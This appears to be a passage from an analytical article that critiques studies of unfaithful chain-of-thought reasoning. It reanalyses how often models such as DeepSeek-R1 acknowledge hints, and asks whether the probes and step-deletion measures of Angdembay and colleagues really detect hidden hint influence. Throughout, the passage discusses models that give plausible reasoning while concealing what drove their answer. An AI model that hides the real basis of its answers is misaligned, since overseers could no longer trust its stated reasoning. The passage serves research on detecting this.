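
With $r$ at 2% and $s$ at 20%, a tenth of the changes are due to chance. Correcting for this raises DeepSeek-R1's rate from 59% to 66% and DeepSeek-V3's from 7% to 8%. In the least favourable case within the quoted ranges, with $r$ at 5% and $s$ at 10%, half the changes would be due to chance and DeepSeek-V3's rate would rise only to 14%. Chance could explain the whole gap between the two models only if it caused about 88% of DeepSeek-V3's changes. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models on this hint therefore remains large after the correction.

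The correction is probably smaller than these examples suggest. If the 1% to 5% includes changes to any option, the share that switch to the hinted one by chance will be lower. Chua and Evans ran everything at temperature zero, which should also limit chance changes, although the setting may have had no effect on DeepSeek-R1.

Individual acknowledgement rates are less certain for hints that rarely changed an answer, because $r/s$ grows as $s$ shrinks. The correction hardly changes rates near zero, because dividing them by any plausible value still gives a number near zero. For example, every model acknowledged the influence close to 0% of the time when a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" A separate problem with that figure is that some of the models may have changed their answers because they rechecked their work.

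### When a rerun solves the problem without the hint

Chance matters much more if the hint points to the correct answer and the tester uses only questions that the model has just got wrong. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did this to collect examples of hidden influence from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They asked each model a set of mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. When an answer was wrong, they asked again, this time giving the correct answer as the user's opinion. They kept the responses that gave the correct answer without mentioning the hint, 185 from Llama and 70 from Qwen.

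They then reran the problems behind these responses without the hint, and the models solved 59% of them in a single rerun. Only 25% of Llama's problems and 29% of Qwen's went unsolved in two reruns. If every problem had the same 41% chance of failure, 17% would go unsolved twice, so some problems must have been consistently harder than others.

Selecting problems that the model got wrong once makes a useless hint look helpful. In this case, probably more than half of the changed answers did not need the hint. If the model solves a problem on 60% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, 100 attempts with the hint would produce 80 changed answers, of which 60, or three-quarters, would have been correct anyway. As long as the hint never makes the right answer less likely, the 59% is therefore the minimum share of changes that would have happened without it.

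Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the label records a change between two sampled answers and does not show that the model was unable to solve the problem. They also treat the claim that the model reasoned backwards from the hinted answer as an inference. But they illustrate the phenomenon with a problem on which Llama first answered E and then, given a hint, produced a sound-looking derivation of B. They remark that nothing on the surface separates this text from genuine reasoning. It may have been genuine reasoning, with the model happening to solve the problem the second time.

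### What the stricter subset showed

Angdembay and colleagues used the collected responses to train *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes were trained to distinguish responses with a hidden hint from responses in which the model had solved the problem unaided. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. On held-out responses, the probes reached 0.75 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen.

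This success may partly reflect difficulty, because the hinted responses all came from problems that the model had failed once and the others from problems it had solved. Probes given only the question reached about 0.65. A more informative test applied the probes to a separate benchmark in which human annotators had labelled unfaithful reasoning. Among wrong answers, Llama's probes identified this reasoning slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.62 (p = 0.017). The question-only probe did not transfer to the benchmark, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the result. Qwen's probes, trained on the same kind of mathematics problems, did not detect the unfaithful reasoning.

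They then repeated the test on Llama with a stricter subset of 47 hinted responses. The average AUROC was 0.60, but the p-value rose to 0.078. They conclude that the effect stayed the same size and that the sample is too small for significance. If accidental changes had been diluting a real signal, the cleaner subset should have produced a stronger signal. The estimate fell slightly instead, but with 47 examples that could easily be chance, so the result is indeterminate.

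The same concern applies to another finding by Angdembay and colleagues. A common measure of faithfulness deletes each step of a chain of thought in turn and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the model used the step. When they compared this measure with human labels, its AUROC was 0.35, so unfaithful reasoning usually got a higher score than faithful reasoning. They saw the same reversal on the hinted mathematics responses, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen.

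The published explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while one that is justifying a given answer can't. Baseline variability could also explain the result. Probabilities near 50% move most easily, so the measure would be high for any unstable answer, whether or not its reasoning was faithful. The human-labelled data are consistent with both explanations. Correct answers with faithful reasoning averaged 0.23 on the measure, while the other three groups (correct but unfaithful, wrong but faithful, and wrong and unfaithful) averaged between 0.37 and 0.41.

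The hinted responses can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because the "genuine" group consists of problems that the model solved at the first attempt and the hinted group consists of problems that it failed at least once. It would help to compare faithful and unfaithful responses only among problems with similar success rates over repeated runs. If the reversal disappeared, the measure would have been measuring instability, and if it remained, the explanation offered by Angdembay and colleagues would look much stronger.
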